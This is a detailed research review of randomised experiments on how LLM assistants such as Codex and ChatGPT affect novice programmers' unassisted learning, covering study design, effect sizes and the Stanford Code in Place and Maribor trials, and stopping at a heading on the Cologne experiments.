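# Does a language-model assistant help or hurt people learning to program? Evidence from randomised experiments

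## What these experiments measure

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on vast amounts of text, that answers written requests in words or code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, uses an LLM, as do the code generators in many programming editors and the automated tutors that some universities offer with their courses. In this report, "assistant" means any such tool that a learner can consult. Most students now use one regularly, and programming teachers disagree about whether that is good for them.

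Since 2023, researchers have run randomised experiments to find out whether assistants help or hurt learning. They randomly choose which learners may use an assistant while studying, then test everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) surveys such trials in programming and other subjects. It concludes that assistants reliably improve the work people do with them, but that their effect on what people can later do alone ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive.

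### A tutor or a shortcut

An assistant can do a beginner's exercises without help. For one of the first controlled trials, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) entered the 45 exercises from their Python course into Codex, an OpenAI code generator, which solved 41 of them with no rewording. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) used ChatGPT in their experiments at the University of Cologne, and it could solve every question they set.

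Assistants also complete half-written code, repair faulty code and explain what a piece of code does. Learners do not need technical vocabulary to use them. Someone who has never heard the word "loop" can ask how to make the computer do something ten times, and ask again if they do not understand the answer.

Lehmann and colleagues drew two opposite predictions from these abilities and registered both before collecting data, so that they could not adjust either to fit the results.

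One prediction is that an assistant helps learners by acting as a tutor. Personal tutoring helps students learn, but few students get it. An LLM offers something like it to everyone at any hour, so a learner who is stuck can get an explanation instead of giving up. Kazemitabaar and colleagues add that beginners struggle with the exact spelling and punctuation a programming language requires, and that a tool that fixes those errors might free them to think about the problem itself.

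The other prediction is that an assistant hurts learning by letting people skip practice. People learn to program largely by programming, and a learner who asks for the finished answer misses the chance to work it out. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, describe generating code this way as a route to finishing the task without much of a learning stage. In a related finding that psychologists call desirable difficulties, practice that feels harder because the learner has to recall things, check them and correct mistakes often leads to more lasting learning than practice that goes smoothly. If that holds here, Fan argues, an assistant that takes over the effort also removes chances to learn. Lehmann and colleagues mention two further risks. LLMs sometimes produce falsehoods, which beginners are badly placed to spot, and a chat can wander off the subject and take up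 study time.

An assistant can both help and hurt the same learner. She may get a good explanation from it and, minutes later, paste in an answer it wrote. She may also cover more topics with it but understand each one less well. We cannot work out by reasoning alone which effect is larger, or by how much.

### The basic design

The Cologne experiments closely follow the usual design. Students came to a laboratory and took a 20-minute pre-test of 20 short programming questions. They then spent 45 minutes on a self-paced introduction to Python in 24 parts, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. Students were randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group had ChatGPT in a window beside the exercises, and the control group had the same lesson without it. Nobody could move on early, so both groups had the same amount of time. Everyone then took a post-test without an assistant.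 It had 20 new questions, each matched to a pre-test question by topic, and students earned a euro for every correct answer.

Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about cause. It makes the groups alike on average in talent, motivation, experience and unmeasured traits, so a difference at the end comes from either access to the assistant or chance. A pre-test helps researchers account for some of the chance differences. In the first Cologne experiment, the students assigned access to the assistant had, by chance, solved an average of 3.6 pre-test questions, against the control group's 3.1. Comparing only post-test scores would have attributed part of that head start to ChatGPT. Researchers therefore compare the gains from pre-test to post-test or adjust the final scores statistically.

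Some trials add a retention test, a further unassisted test days or weeks later. Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave theirs a week after the post-test. The delay matters because people forget. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic such as gene editing, tested them, then gave them an unannounced second test about a week later. Students who studied without AI fell from 56.9 to 50.0 per cent correct.

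The experiments vary in length and design. Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour per person, while Kazemitabaar and colleagues' took three weeks. Some researchers also randomise the kind of assistant. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich, reports a trial in which 275 students used either a tutor that gave hints but withheld full solutions, unrestricted ChatGPT, or only ordinary web resources.

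### Why the test has to be unassisted

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, base their argument on an old distinction in psychology between performance and learning. Performance is what a person visibly does during a task, with whatever support is available. Learning is a lasting change, which shows when the person can keep a skill and apply it elsewhere without help. Their example of the difference is a student who crams the night before an exam, does well and soon forgets it all.

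An assistant widens the gap between performance on a task and learning. A beginner who pastes an exercise into ChatGPT and pastes back the reply can get full marks, but those marks reflect ChatGPT's ability, not the beginner's. Yan and colleagues say researchers often overlook this. They cite a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 69 papers to measure "student learning" and reported a large gain in "academic performance". They think the gain probably reflects success on the immediate task. In another study they cite, students gave better feedback on their classmates' work with AI help, but the improvement shrank once the help was removed.

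Researchers therefore remove the assistant before taking the main measurement. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 adults worked on fractions, and some had an AI model in a sidebar for twelve problems. The researchers then removed it without warning and compared the groups on three further problems, which were the same for everyone.

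A reasonable objection to testing learners without an assistant is that professional programmers use assistants all day, so learners may never work in that condition. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) makes a version of this point by counting the ability to produce code with an LLM among the things a student might learn. An unassisted test does not measure that ability. Shen and Tamkin answer that people still need their own knowledge to notice when an assistant's code is wrong. Their quiz therefore asked people to find errors, read code and explain concepts, but not to write code. The Cologne post-test consisted of writing code, so two trials can both report an "unassisted test" and have measured rather different skills.

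### Access and use

Researchers can give learners access to an assistant, but they cannot make them use it, or use it in any particular way. Nie and colleagues offered a chat with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to 3,581 people in a free online programming course, and 510 of them (14.2 per cent) tried it before the exam. Contractor and Reyes allowed some students to use AI, and about 70 per cent of them did. In the first Cologne experiment, six students never sent the assistant a message.

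People assigned to work without AI sometimes use it anyway. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their study on a crowdworking website, 35 per cent of the group without AI did so. After stricter warnings about a quarter still did, and the researchers moved to another website where they could record screens.

Random assignment therefore supports a comparison between everyone who had access and everyone who did not, whether or not they used the AI. Statisticians call the difference an intent-to-treat effect. Contractor and Reyes found a gain of 7.2 percentage points on the test straight after the lesson. If only about seven in ten students with access used the AI and the rest gained nothing, the users must have gained more than 7.2 points on average. Dividing 7.2 by the share of users gives Contractor and Reyes's estimate of 10.4 points for students who used AI because they had access. This calculation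 assumes that access had no effect on students who didn't use the AI. Nie and colleagues warn that it might, since an email announcing a new AI tool could change how a student behaves even if she never opens the chat. The effect of access may still be the more useful number for a school because, as Contractor and Reyes point out, institutions can permit AI but cannot force students to use it.

Comparing users with non-users directly can give a misleading picture of a tool's effect, as the online course shows. Overall, 44.1 per cent of students with access to the chat took the optional exam, compared with 48.4 per cent of the control group. But among students with access, 62.4 per cent of those who tried the chat took the exam, compared with 41.1 per cent of those who did not. The most likely explanation for this second gap is that keener students were the ones who tried the chat.

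Claims about how learners use an assistant have the same problem. Some learners mostly ask it to do the exercise (solution requests), and others mostly ask it to explain (explanation requests). If the second group does better on the test, the requests may be the reason, or those students might have done better anyway. Among the trials reviewed, Fan found none that had randomised how much of the thinking learners did for themselves. Evidence about habits of use is therefore weaker than evidence about access, even when both come from the same experiment.

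### Effect sizes, intervals and null results

In a hypothetical trial of 100 beginners, 50 have access to an assistant and 50 do not. On a 20-question post-test, the group with access averages 11 correct answers and the group without averages 10.

Whether one extra question is a large difference depends on how much learners' scores vary within each group, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 4 questions in both groups, roughly two thirds of learners score within 4 questions of their group's average. The effect is then the difference divided by the SD, 1/4, or 0.25 SD. Researchers report effects in this form, often called Cohen's *d* or Hedges' *g*, to put results from different tests on a common scale, such as one question out of 20 and two points out of 27.

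A different sample of learners would have produced a somewhat different gap. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is 4 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.8 questions. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from −0.6 to 2.6 questions, or −0.15 to 0.65 SD. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain such an interval as the range of effects most compatible with the data, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. If the same method were used in many valid studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

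Since this interval includes zero, the invented trial has a null result. Its data are compatible with no effect, but also with a modest loss or a gain of 0.6 SD, which would be a major success. Greenland and colleagues list "nonsignificant, therefore no effect" as a standard misreading of statistics, and according to Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, about half of scientific papers make this mistake. To show that an assistant makes no real difference, researchers have to decide beforehand on the smallest difference that matters, then check that the interval excludes it. Halsey uses a slightly narrower 90% interval for this check. In the invented trial, that interval still extends to 2.3 questions, so if a difference of one question matters, the trial can't show that the assistant makes no real difference. With 400 learners and the same averages, the 95% interval would shrink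 to between 0.2 and 1.8 questions, and the same one-question gap would count as a positive finding.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled ten programming studies and found an effect of AI on learning of 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Results varied widely across the studies, perhaps partly because students in some of them could use the AI during the test.

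An effect of 0.14 SD, if real, would be respectable for an education programme. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, reports a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials and classes anything above 0.20 as large. Human tutoring programmes average 0.29. The comparison is rough, because Kraft's trials used standardised achievement tests, while many of the programming trials test exactly what a short lesson has just taught. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's older rule of thumb calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but the Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that these cut-offs come from social psychology experiments more than fifty years old, mostly on American students. A trial with a few dozen learners is unlikely to detect an effect of 0.14 SD.

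### Who counts as a novice

The novices in these trials differ in age and background. Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught 69 children aged 10 to 17, with an average age of 12.5, who had never programmed in a text-based language. The Cologne participants were more like the familiar case of first-year university students in an introductory programming course. They were enrolled students, and 79 per cent of those in the first experiment had no experience of Python. Nie and colleagues' online course was also for beginners, but their average age was 31 and they lived in 146 countries.

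Most of Shen and Tamkin's 52 participants were working developers, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. They were novices only in that none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several jobs at the same time. In Fan's framework, inexperience is relative to a subject, so a professional picking up an unfamiliar library is a learner there and an expert elsewhere.

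The difference between experienced developers and beginners matters for both predictions. An experienced developer often knows enough to notice a mistake in an assistant's answer, while a twelve-year-old in her first week of Python has to take the answer on trust. But the developer, with a job to finish and years of habit, may be quicker to hand over the whole task. A result from one group is therefore weak evidence about the other.

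## Children learning Python with a code generator (2023)

Kazemitabaar and colleagues published their trial in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and describe it as the first controlled study of people learning to program with and without an AI code generator. The children used a version of Codex that turned typed requests into code but, unlike ChatGPT, did not hold a conversation or explain anything. They could ask it only for solutions or parts of solutions. If assistants hurt beginners by letting them skip the work, this trial was a likely place to see it, but the researchers detected no harm.

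### Ten sessions, two kinds of task

The children came from coding camps in two North American cities and joined by video call. In the first session, the researchers taught basic programming ideas in Scratch, a language in which children snap blocks together instead of typing, and gave a 25-question multiple-choice test. They then paired children with similar scores and randomly gave one child in each pair access to Codex. Ninety children started. Twenty-one dropped out or missed too much, 11 of them after the first session, which left 33 in the Codex group and 36 in the control group. The remaining groups had similar Scratch scores, 62.7 and 60 per cent, but *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* rated the trial at high risk of bias, as it did most of the other randomised learning studies it pooled.

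Seven training sessions of 90 minutes followed. Children worked at their own pace through 45 tasks in a fixed order, from variables to loops and arrays (lists of values). In each task, they wrote a program and then changed it. For example, one task was to write a program that rolls a die and shows a message if it lands on six, then change it to roll twice and show a message if the rolls match. The Codex group could use the generator to write the first program but not to change it.

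The generator was a text box next to the code editor. A child typed a request in English and clicked a button, and the code appeared at the cursor. The software sent Codex the request, any code the child had already written, and six sample requests with simple answers, so that the new code would suit a beginner and fit the program. A child could complete 41 of the 45 writing tasks by pasting the task description into the generator unchanged. Three of the other descriptions needed slight rewording, and on the fourth Codex left out the line that loads Python's random-number tools.

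Instructors also helped both groups. They checked each submitted program without knowing whose it was and sent back incorrect ones with a comment. At first they said only what was wrong, then added hints if the child stayed stuck. Children could move on once an instructor accepted the program, or skip the task after a minimum time of three to twelve minutes. Anyone who skipped a writing task got a correct solution to use in the changing part, so children in the control group saw some ready-made answers too.

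### What happened during practice

The Codex group completed 90.9 per cent of the training tasks and the control group 79.0 per cent, a ratio of 1.15 (p = .006, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if access made no difference). The gap was much wider on the writing tasks, where the Codex group scored 80.1 per cent against 44.4, a ratio of 1.8 and a difference of 1.67 SD. They took 210 seconds per task instead of 361 and made 1.28 errors instead of 2.17. Most of the errors they avoided were syntax errors (mistakes in Python's spelling and punctuation). On the changing tasks, where neither group had Codex, they scored 66.2 per cent against 58.4, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = .20).

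In *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks*, Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues (2023) separately analysed the Codex group's 1,666 logged requests. Children asked for the whole solution in 43 per cent of requests, the next piece of a program in 37 per cent, and a repair in 7 per cent. They copied about half of their requests, wholly or partly, from the task description. On 400 tasks they pasted in the description and submitted Codex's output without writing any code themselves.

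Some children used Codex more thoughtfully. One, who had forgotten the colon and indentation that a Python loop needs, asked for code to say hello ten times and used the result as a model to correct a different loop. Fourteen of the 33 children submitted generated code unchanged on more than half of the tasks, while ten did so on fewer than four tasks. One child disliked getting "the direct answer" instead of hints, and another complained that the code came without an explanation.

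### The tests without Codex

The children took one test the day after training and another a week later. Each test had five tasks on writing code, five on changing code and 40 multiple-choice questions. The children had no code generator, Python guide or feedback during the tests. The tasks resembled those from training, so the tests measured whether children could repeat what they had practised, not whether they could apply it to unfamiliar kinds of problems.

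| Unassisted test | Codex group (% correct) | Control group (% correct) | Difference (SD) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next day: writing code | 61.3 | 62.9 | −0.05 | .84 |
| Next day: changing code | 59.7 | 59.3 | 0.01 | .95 |
| Next day: multiple choice | 49.3 | 42.0 | 0.30 | .23 |
| One week later: writing code | 59.1 | 49.8 | 0.28 | .26 |
| One week later: changing code | 47.5 | 34.8 | 0.41 | .09 |
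| One week later: multiple choice | 44.1 | 34.6 | 0.38 | .13 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at p < .05. The 1.67 SD lead from practice had disappeared by the next day, when the groups were almost level at writing and changing code. *It's Complicated* (2026), a study of AI-written feedback in a programming course, still cites the trial to illustrate the difference between supported practice and later independent performance.

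A week later the Codex group was ahead on all three parts, but they made more errors while writing code, 1.58 per task against the control group's 0.99 (p = .042). Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest this is because the control group skipped 33 per cent of the tasks and the Codex group only 14 per cent. A child who gives up on a task early has less chance to make errors in it.

The scoring method probably also raised the control group's average. For both tests, the researchers left out tasks on any topic that a child had got less than halfway through in training. Fewer children in the control group reached the later, harder topics, so this rule probably removed the hardest questions from more of their scores.

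### Children who already knew some Scratch

The researchers split each group in two by the children's scores on the Scratch test at the start, which gave 16 stronger children with Codex and 18 without. A week after the first test, the stronger children who had used Codex scored 86 per cent on writing code, against 63 for those who had not. They also scored 71 against 49 on changing code and 65 against 44 on multiple choice. The differences were 0.90 to 0.95 SD, with p between .011 and .015. The weaker children scored about the same with or without Codex, at 34 and 36 per cent on writing code.

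Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that the stronger children already understood ideas such as loops and conditions, and could learn how Python expresses them by reading the generated code. A child who doesn't know what a loop is for would learn less from reading one. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers compared the groups on six unassisted measures in each half of the sample, and making more comparisons increases the likelihood of a few low p-values by chance. If they had corrected for the number of comparisons, as they did when they compared topics, none of the 12 differences would have been significant.

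To show that prior knowledge matters, a study must also show that stronger children benefit reliably more than weaker ones. I checked this roughly using the published averages and standard deviations. On writing code a week later, the stronger children's benefit was 25 percentage points larger (95% interval about 0 to 50). It was 17 points larger on changing code, though the interval includes zero (−6 to 40), and 22 points larger on multiple choice (3 to 41). Other researchers would need to replicate the pattern before schools relied on it.

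### Why no harm appeared

After every writing task, every child had to change a program by hand. A child who had pasted in a generated program had to read it closely enough to alter it, usually with an instructor checking the result. So the Codex group did about half of their coding exercises without Codex throughout the three weeks. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that children may have learned Python from this half. They also compare modifying a working program supplied by Codex to a common way of teaching beginners, in which pupils first run a working program, then modify it, and then write their own.

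The adults in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* had no regular unaided practice. When the researchers took away their AI help with fractions, they did worse than people who had never had it. This contrast is only weak evidence that regular unaided work protected the children, because the two experiments also differed in subject, age, length and tool.

The children's trial cannot test this explanation directly, because both groups did the changing tasks. A direct test would need some children, with and without Codex, to do only writing tasks. In the trial's logs, when children produced a whole program with a single request, they scored 96 per cent on the writing task but only 62 per cent on changing the program afterwards. When they wrote the program by hand, they scored 63 per cent on writing and 73 per cent on changing. Children may have understood programs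 that Codex wrote less well, and the changing tasks may have helped them catch up before the tests. But they also used Codex more for loops and arrays, where changing code was harder in any case, and those who relied on it most may have been weaker to begin with.

In the log analysis, Kazemitabaar and colleagues also checked whether children who more often asked for a whole solution in a single request did worse on the later tests. They tended to, but the trend was not significant. Children who wrote part of each program and generated the rest tended to do better, though this was not significant either. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which tests ways of making learners work through generated code, later described the unaided skills of children who had relied on AI as "consistently diminished",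 a stronger claim than the log analysis supports.

Human feedback could also have protected the children by catching misunderstandings early. The Codex group did not get extra help from instructors. Both groups received similar amounts of feedback, and the Codex group received slightly fewer direct hints (2.9 per child against 3.7, p = .25). But every child had instructors, so the trial cannot show what would happen to a twelve-year-old using a code generator alone at home.

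The small sample is the only explanation that can be tested with the published numbers. With 33 children in one group and 36 in the other, each 95% interval extends about 0.48 SD either side of the estimate. For writing code the day after training, the interval runs from −0.53 to 0.43 SD, so the trial can't rule out a loss of half a standard deviation. A week later, it runs from −0.20 to 0.76 SD for writing code and from −0.07 to 0.89 SD for changing it, which is compatible with a small loss but not a large one. The true effect would have to be about 0.67 SD for a trial of this size to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

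The sample size is enough to explain why the study might have missed a modest loss in learning. It does not explain why children who handed Codex nearly half of their writing tasks, each in a single request, did about as well as children who wrote their own code. The most plausible reason is that they also had to change code without Codex, though nobody has tested this.

The time Codex saved may also have made up for some lost practice. Contractor and Reyes point out that learners in this trial decided how long to spend on each task, so the results combine Codex's effect on how children used their time with its effect on how much they learned per minute. The Codex group finished writing tasks faster and got further through the course. In that group, 23 of the 33 children completed the last topic, arrays, compared with 9 of the 36 in the control group. On the next day's multiple-choice questions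 about arrays, the Codex group scored 32 per cent and the control group 13 per cent (p = .007). The Codex group may have learned less from each task and still kept up because they covered more topics. Comparing only children who got equally far would not settle this, because access to Codex affected who got that far.

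## ChatGPT offered during whole programming courses

The children in the Codex trial used the generator as part of a lesson, and instructors checked every program they submitted. In an ordinary course, students decide whether to use an assistant, and those in a control group can use one too. Three studies published in 2024 followed students through several weeks of a course under roughly these conditions. The largest, by Nie and colleagues, found that offering a chatbot reduced the number of students who took the exam, but its evidence on whether using the chatbot helped students learn is much weaker.

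### An email in week 4

Code in Place is a free online Python course from Stanford University, with video lectures, weekly homework and weekly classes led by human teachers. In spring 2023, 8,762 people enrolled. The 5,831 who finished the first week's assignments entered the trial. Of these, 3,581 received an email in week 4 saying they had "been selected for early access" to GPT inside the course, and a ChatGPT button appeared on their course home page. The other 2,250 got neither.

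The chat looked like ChatGPT, but the researchers discouraged students from asking it for solutions. Before starting, students saw a page of rules saying they could ask what a variable in a loop was for, but not for the solution to a weekly task. The page also warned that relying on GPT too much could make programming harder to learn. The researchers put the homework questions into GPT-4's instructions so that it would not readily give the answers. Students tried to get those answers in only 1 to 4 per cent of conversations. Between 38 and 53 per cent were about clarifying a concept, depending on which example questions the page suggested. The trial therefore tested something closer to a tutor that gives hints than to unrestricted ChatGPT.

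The optional exam came after about nine days of access. It had five coding problems, which the course staff designed to take 50 minutes in total. Students took it online and received comments instead of a mark, and the researchers converted the comments into a score out of 100. The course certificate recorded only that a student had attempted the exam, so students had little reason to cheat. The researchers found no exam questions in the chat logs, but they could not see whether anyone had used the public version of ChatGPT, so they could not confirm that students worked unassisted.

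### Fewer students took the exam

| Group | Students | Took the exam | Average score of those who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the chat | 3,581 | 44.1% | 87.0 |
| No access | 2,250 | 48.4% | 86.1 |
| Access, used it before the exam | 510 | 62.4% | 88.4 |
| Access, did not use it | 3,071 | 41.1% | 86.6 |

Access lowered exam-taking by 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.7 to 6.9), a result that remained significant after Nie and colleagues corrected for the 15 statistical tests they ran (p = .020). The two groups had completed homework at similar rates before the email, but by week 6 the group with access was 4.6 points behind (1.9 to 7.2). Attendance at the weekly classes also fell by about three points, but that difference was not significant after the correction.

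These results surprised the researchers, because new features usually make students more active for a while. When earlier experiments in the same course announced other new tools in the same way, participation rose each time, so annoyance at another email is unlikely to explain the results.

Nie and colleagues offer several other explanations for the fall in exam-taking. One is that a reminder of what GPT-4 could do might have made a programming job seem less worthwhile, and nearly half of the students had said they were taking the course to get one. In support, they point out that exam-taking fell most among students aged 23 to 40 and among those with a little programming experience. In the second group it fell by 7.5 percentage points (3.1 to 12.0). A direct check gives the explanation less support. Among students with access, 43.4 per cent of those who wanted a programming job took the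 exam, against 44.7 per cent of the others. That gap is tiny, and without the same figures for the control group we can't tell whether the offer caused it.

Some students told the course staff that they distrusted AI, and others may have found it demoralising to struggle with something a machine does easily. A more positive possibility is that students discovered ChatGPT through the email and left the course to learn from it directly. Only 2 per cent of surveyed students said they had used ChatGPT outside the course, which counts against this, though students who had left were probably less likely to answer. The trial randomised the offer of ChatGPT but none of these reasons, so it cannot show which of them are right.

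### The apparent exception in poorer countries

Nie and colleagues sorted the students' countries by the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines health, schooling and living standards. In the 16 countries with the lowest scores, among them Nigeria, Pakistan and Haiti, the offer seemed to increase exam participation instead. Of the students with access, 42.3 per cent took the exam, compared with 27.5 per cent of those without.

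The paper's abstract reports this result, but it rests on 180 students, 111 with access and 69 without. The interval runs from 0.6 to 29.0 points, and the p-value rises from .045 to .68 after the correction. The chat itself is very unlikely to have produced the whole difference. At the control group's rate, about 31 of the 111 students with access would have taken the exam, and 47 did. Only 16 students in this group used the chat, so it could explain all 16 extra exam-takers only if every student who used it would otherwise have skipped the exam. Either the email encouraged people who never opened the chat, or much of the difference is luck.

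The estimates for single countries are even less informative. Among countries with at least 20 students, the effect on exam-taking ranged from a rise of 32.1 percentage points in Hungary to a fall of 28.7 in South Africa. With 20 students split between two groups, the standard error is over 20 percentage points, so effects this large would appear in some countries by chance even if offering ChatGPT had the same effect in all of them.

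### Dilution

The exam scores of the two groups differed by 0.9 points out of 100, or 0.05 SD, which appears to be a precise finding that access made almost no difference. The result is weak evidence about the effect of using the chat, because only 14.2 per cent of students with access used it before the exam. Six in seven of the scores in that group could therefore have come from students who had never opened it.

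As in Contractor and Reyes's trial, if the offer works only through use, the effect on users is the effect of access divided by the share of learners who use the assistant. Here that share is 14.2 per cent, so both the effect and its uncertainty are multiplied by about seven. A gain or loss of 0.1 SD across everyone with access would mean one of 0.7 SD among users. The required sample rises with the square of this factor, so a trial with 14.2 per cent use needs about 50 times as many people as one in which everybody uses the assistant. The 5,831 students here therefore allow the effect on users to be estimated about as precisely as 120 students would if all of them used it.

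Nie and colleagues estimated the effect on users in two ways. The first used only the students who took the exam. Users were more likely to turn up, so about a fifth of the exam-takers with access had used the chat, and the multiplier here is five. This gives a gain of 4.5 points for users, with a 90% interval from −0.3 to 9.7. The second used a statistical model to fill in scores for everyone who skipped the exam, and gave a gain of 6.9 points, or 0.40 SD, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 14.1. The paper's title, which says that the chat increased users' exam performance, is based on this second estimate. That result is not significant after the correction, and a 95% interval would probably include zero.

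A gain of 0.40 SD would also be very large. By Kraft's rough yardstick, it exceeds the average for human tutoring programmes, even though these students had a chatbot for only nine days. Because the estimate is so large and its interval so wide, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

### When the offer itself has an effect

Multiplying by seven depends on the assumption that the offer of ChatGPT affects students only through their use of it, which economists call the exclusion restriction. No one can test this assumption directly. Nie and colleagues consider it reasonable for exam scores, but the exam-taking figures give reason to doubt it.

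The offer reduced the number of exam-takers by about 154 (4.3 per cent of 3,581). If it affected only students who used the chat, all 154 must have been among the 510 users. Since 318 users took the exam, 472 of the 510 (93 per cent) would have taken it without the chat, in a course where fewer than half of the students did. Keen students were more likely to use the chat, but it is hard to believe that this explains so high a rate.

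More plausibly, the offer put off many people who never used it. If using the chat made no difference to whether someone took the exam, the 154 missing exam-takers all came from the 3,071 non-users, whose exam-taking rate fell from about 46 per cent to 41 per cent. The warnings about AI can't explain much of this, because students saw them only on the way into the chat. Most non-users would have seen only the new button and the email, which contained no warnings. Almost 78 per cent of students opened the email.

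A discouraging email does not necessarily bias the estimate for scores, because a student might lose interest in the exam and still score the same if she took it. Nie and colleagues conclude that the offer by itself had little effect on scores, since non-users with access scored about the same as the control group (86.6 against 86.1). But this comparison is not between randomly assigned groups. The control group includes people who would have used the chat, and in both groups only those who chose to take the exam have a score.

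### Who used the chat, and who has a score

One source of selection is students' choice to use the chat, which rules out simply comparing users' 88.4 with the control group's 86.1. Before the offer, users had attended slightly more classes than non-users, were slightly older and lived in somewhat poorer countries. Together, all the characteristics the researchers measured, including a coding exercise from the application, barely predicted who would use the chat. Yet users were 21 percentage points more likely to take the exam. The two groups differed mostly in ways nobody had measured, such as free time or enthusiasm, and adjusting statistically for the measured traits cannot remove those differences. Nie and colleagues therefore relied on random assignment and the multiplication above.

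The offer also changed who took the exam, and random assignment does not correct for this. If the offer mainly discouraged weaker or less committed students from taking the exam, those who did take it would score higher on average even if nobody had learned anything from the chat.

About 9 per cent of the expected exam-takers with access to the chat did not take the exam. If they had taken it and averaged 77, the full group's average would have been 86.1, the same as the control group's, and its advantage in scores would have disappeared. A score of 77 is about half a standard deviation below the average, which is quite plausible for people who give up on an optional exam after an email. If the absent students would have done well, the chat helped more than the published averages indicate.

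The researchers filled in the missing scores with a model that predicted each absent student's score from their background and earlier activity in the course. This assumes that students who are similar on these measures would score similarly whether or not they took the exam. The model's typical error on students who did take the exam was about 19 points, which is about how much the scores vary around their average, so it did hardly better than giving every absent student the average score. Filling in more than half of the scores this way adds little information about the students who missed the exam.

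Nie and colleagues say that counting every absence as zero would be worse, because nearly all the absent students would have scored something. The group with access would go from a small advantage to a deficit, 38.4 points against 41.7, only because fewer of them took the exam.

The exam was also too easy to measure much learning among the better students, since half of the exam-takers in each group scored about 96 or more. Only weaker students could show a large gain, and they may be the ones who didn't take it.

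The trial's most secure finding is therefore the one about participation, because it has outcome data for every student. The researchers point out that even this finding may not apply to a university course, where students who need the credit are less free to stop participating. Chatting with GPT-4 was also new in May 2023, and an email announcing it would be unlikely to have the same effect on students who already use such tools daily.

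### A first-year course in Slovenia

An exam that everyone has to take avoids some of these difficulties. *Computer Science Education in ChatGPT Era* (Kosar, Ostojić and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 182 first-year students at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, in a setting much closer to a compulsory university course than Code in Place was. The students were learning object-oriented programming, which organises programs around units that combine data with the operations on them, and they wrote C++ for more than ten weeks. One group used ChatGPT for its practical assignments and the other did not.

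The groups scored about the same overall (p = .730), on the graded assignments (p = .760) and on midterm exams (p = .856). Kosar and colleagues conclude that beginners can safely use ChatGPT if teachers adapt their courses to it, but the p-values alone are not enough to show that it is safe. If the groups were of equal size, the midterm p-value corresponds to a gap of about 0.03 SD, with a 95% interval extending about 0.29 SD either side. The midterm result is therefore compatible with either a loss or a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation.

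The experiment was probably randomised. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* classed it as an individually randomised trial and rated its risk of bias as high. The experiment's abstract says only that the researchers "divided students into two groups", and it mentions no check that the control group avoided ChatGPT.

Checking whether control students use AI matters a great deal in a ten-week trial. If an assistant lowers its users' exam scores by 0.4 SD, and 80 per cent of the students with access use it but so do 60 per cent of the control group, the groups differ in use by only 20 percentage points and in average score by 0.08 SD. A trial with 182 students would almost certainly find no significant difference. AI use in the control group would shrink a measured benefit in the same way, so it pushes a trial towards a null result whether the assistant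 helps or hurts.

This is a real concern in the Maribor experiment, where the students with ChatGPT got no better marks on the assignments they used it for. That is surprising, because ChatGPT could do most first-year programming exercises by 2024, and the children with Codex did far better than their control group while they had it. The teachers may have designed or graded the assignments so that ChatGPT gave little advantage, as their advice about adapting courses suggests. Nearly everyone may also have got good marks, or both groups may have been using ChatGPT.

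Nie and colleagues logged every conversation in their own chat but, like most researchers running a trial over a whole course, could not see what students did elsewhere. If the 2 per cent in their survey is roughly right, outside use hardly affected their comparison. But many people broke the rules in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, so researchers cannot assume such a low figure is accurate.

### Asking students how much they used it

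*The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education* (2024), another study from Maribor, had no control group. Its 32 second-year students spent nine weeks on four assignments in React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, and all could use any LLM assistant they liked. In the tenth week, they had two hours to build a small application for tracking television shows. They could consult Google and the React documentation but not an LLM, and two teaching assistants watched for violations. After receiving their grades, the students rated on a five-point scale how much they had used LLMs during the earlier weeks.

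Students who reported more use tended to get lower grades. The rank correlation with grades (from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship) was −0.35 for average use, −0.36 for debugging, −0.31 for generating code and −0.20 for explanations. All but the last were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that asking for explanations may be less harmful, but 32 students are too few to distinguish −0.20 from −0.31. They also tested only for negative correlations, which halves the p-values. With the usual two-sided test, only debugging would have a p-value below .05.

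The study is still correlational, even with a supervised final assignment, because nobody assigned the students to use LLMs more or less. A student who is struggling with React has more bugs to ask ChatGPT about, and she would probably have got a lower grade without it too. The researchers recommend that future work look at whether students with lower earlier grades used LLMs more. Until someone does, the correlations fit about equally well with LLMs harming learning and with weaker students using them more.

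## The Cologne experiments: no detectable effect on the Python test

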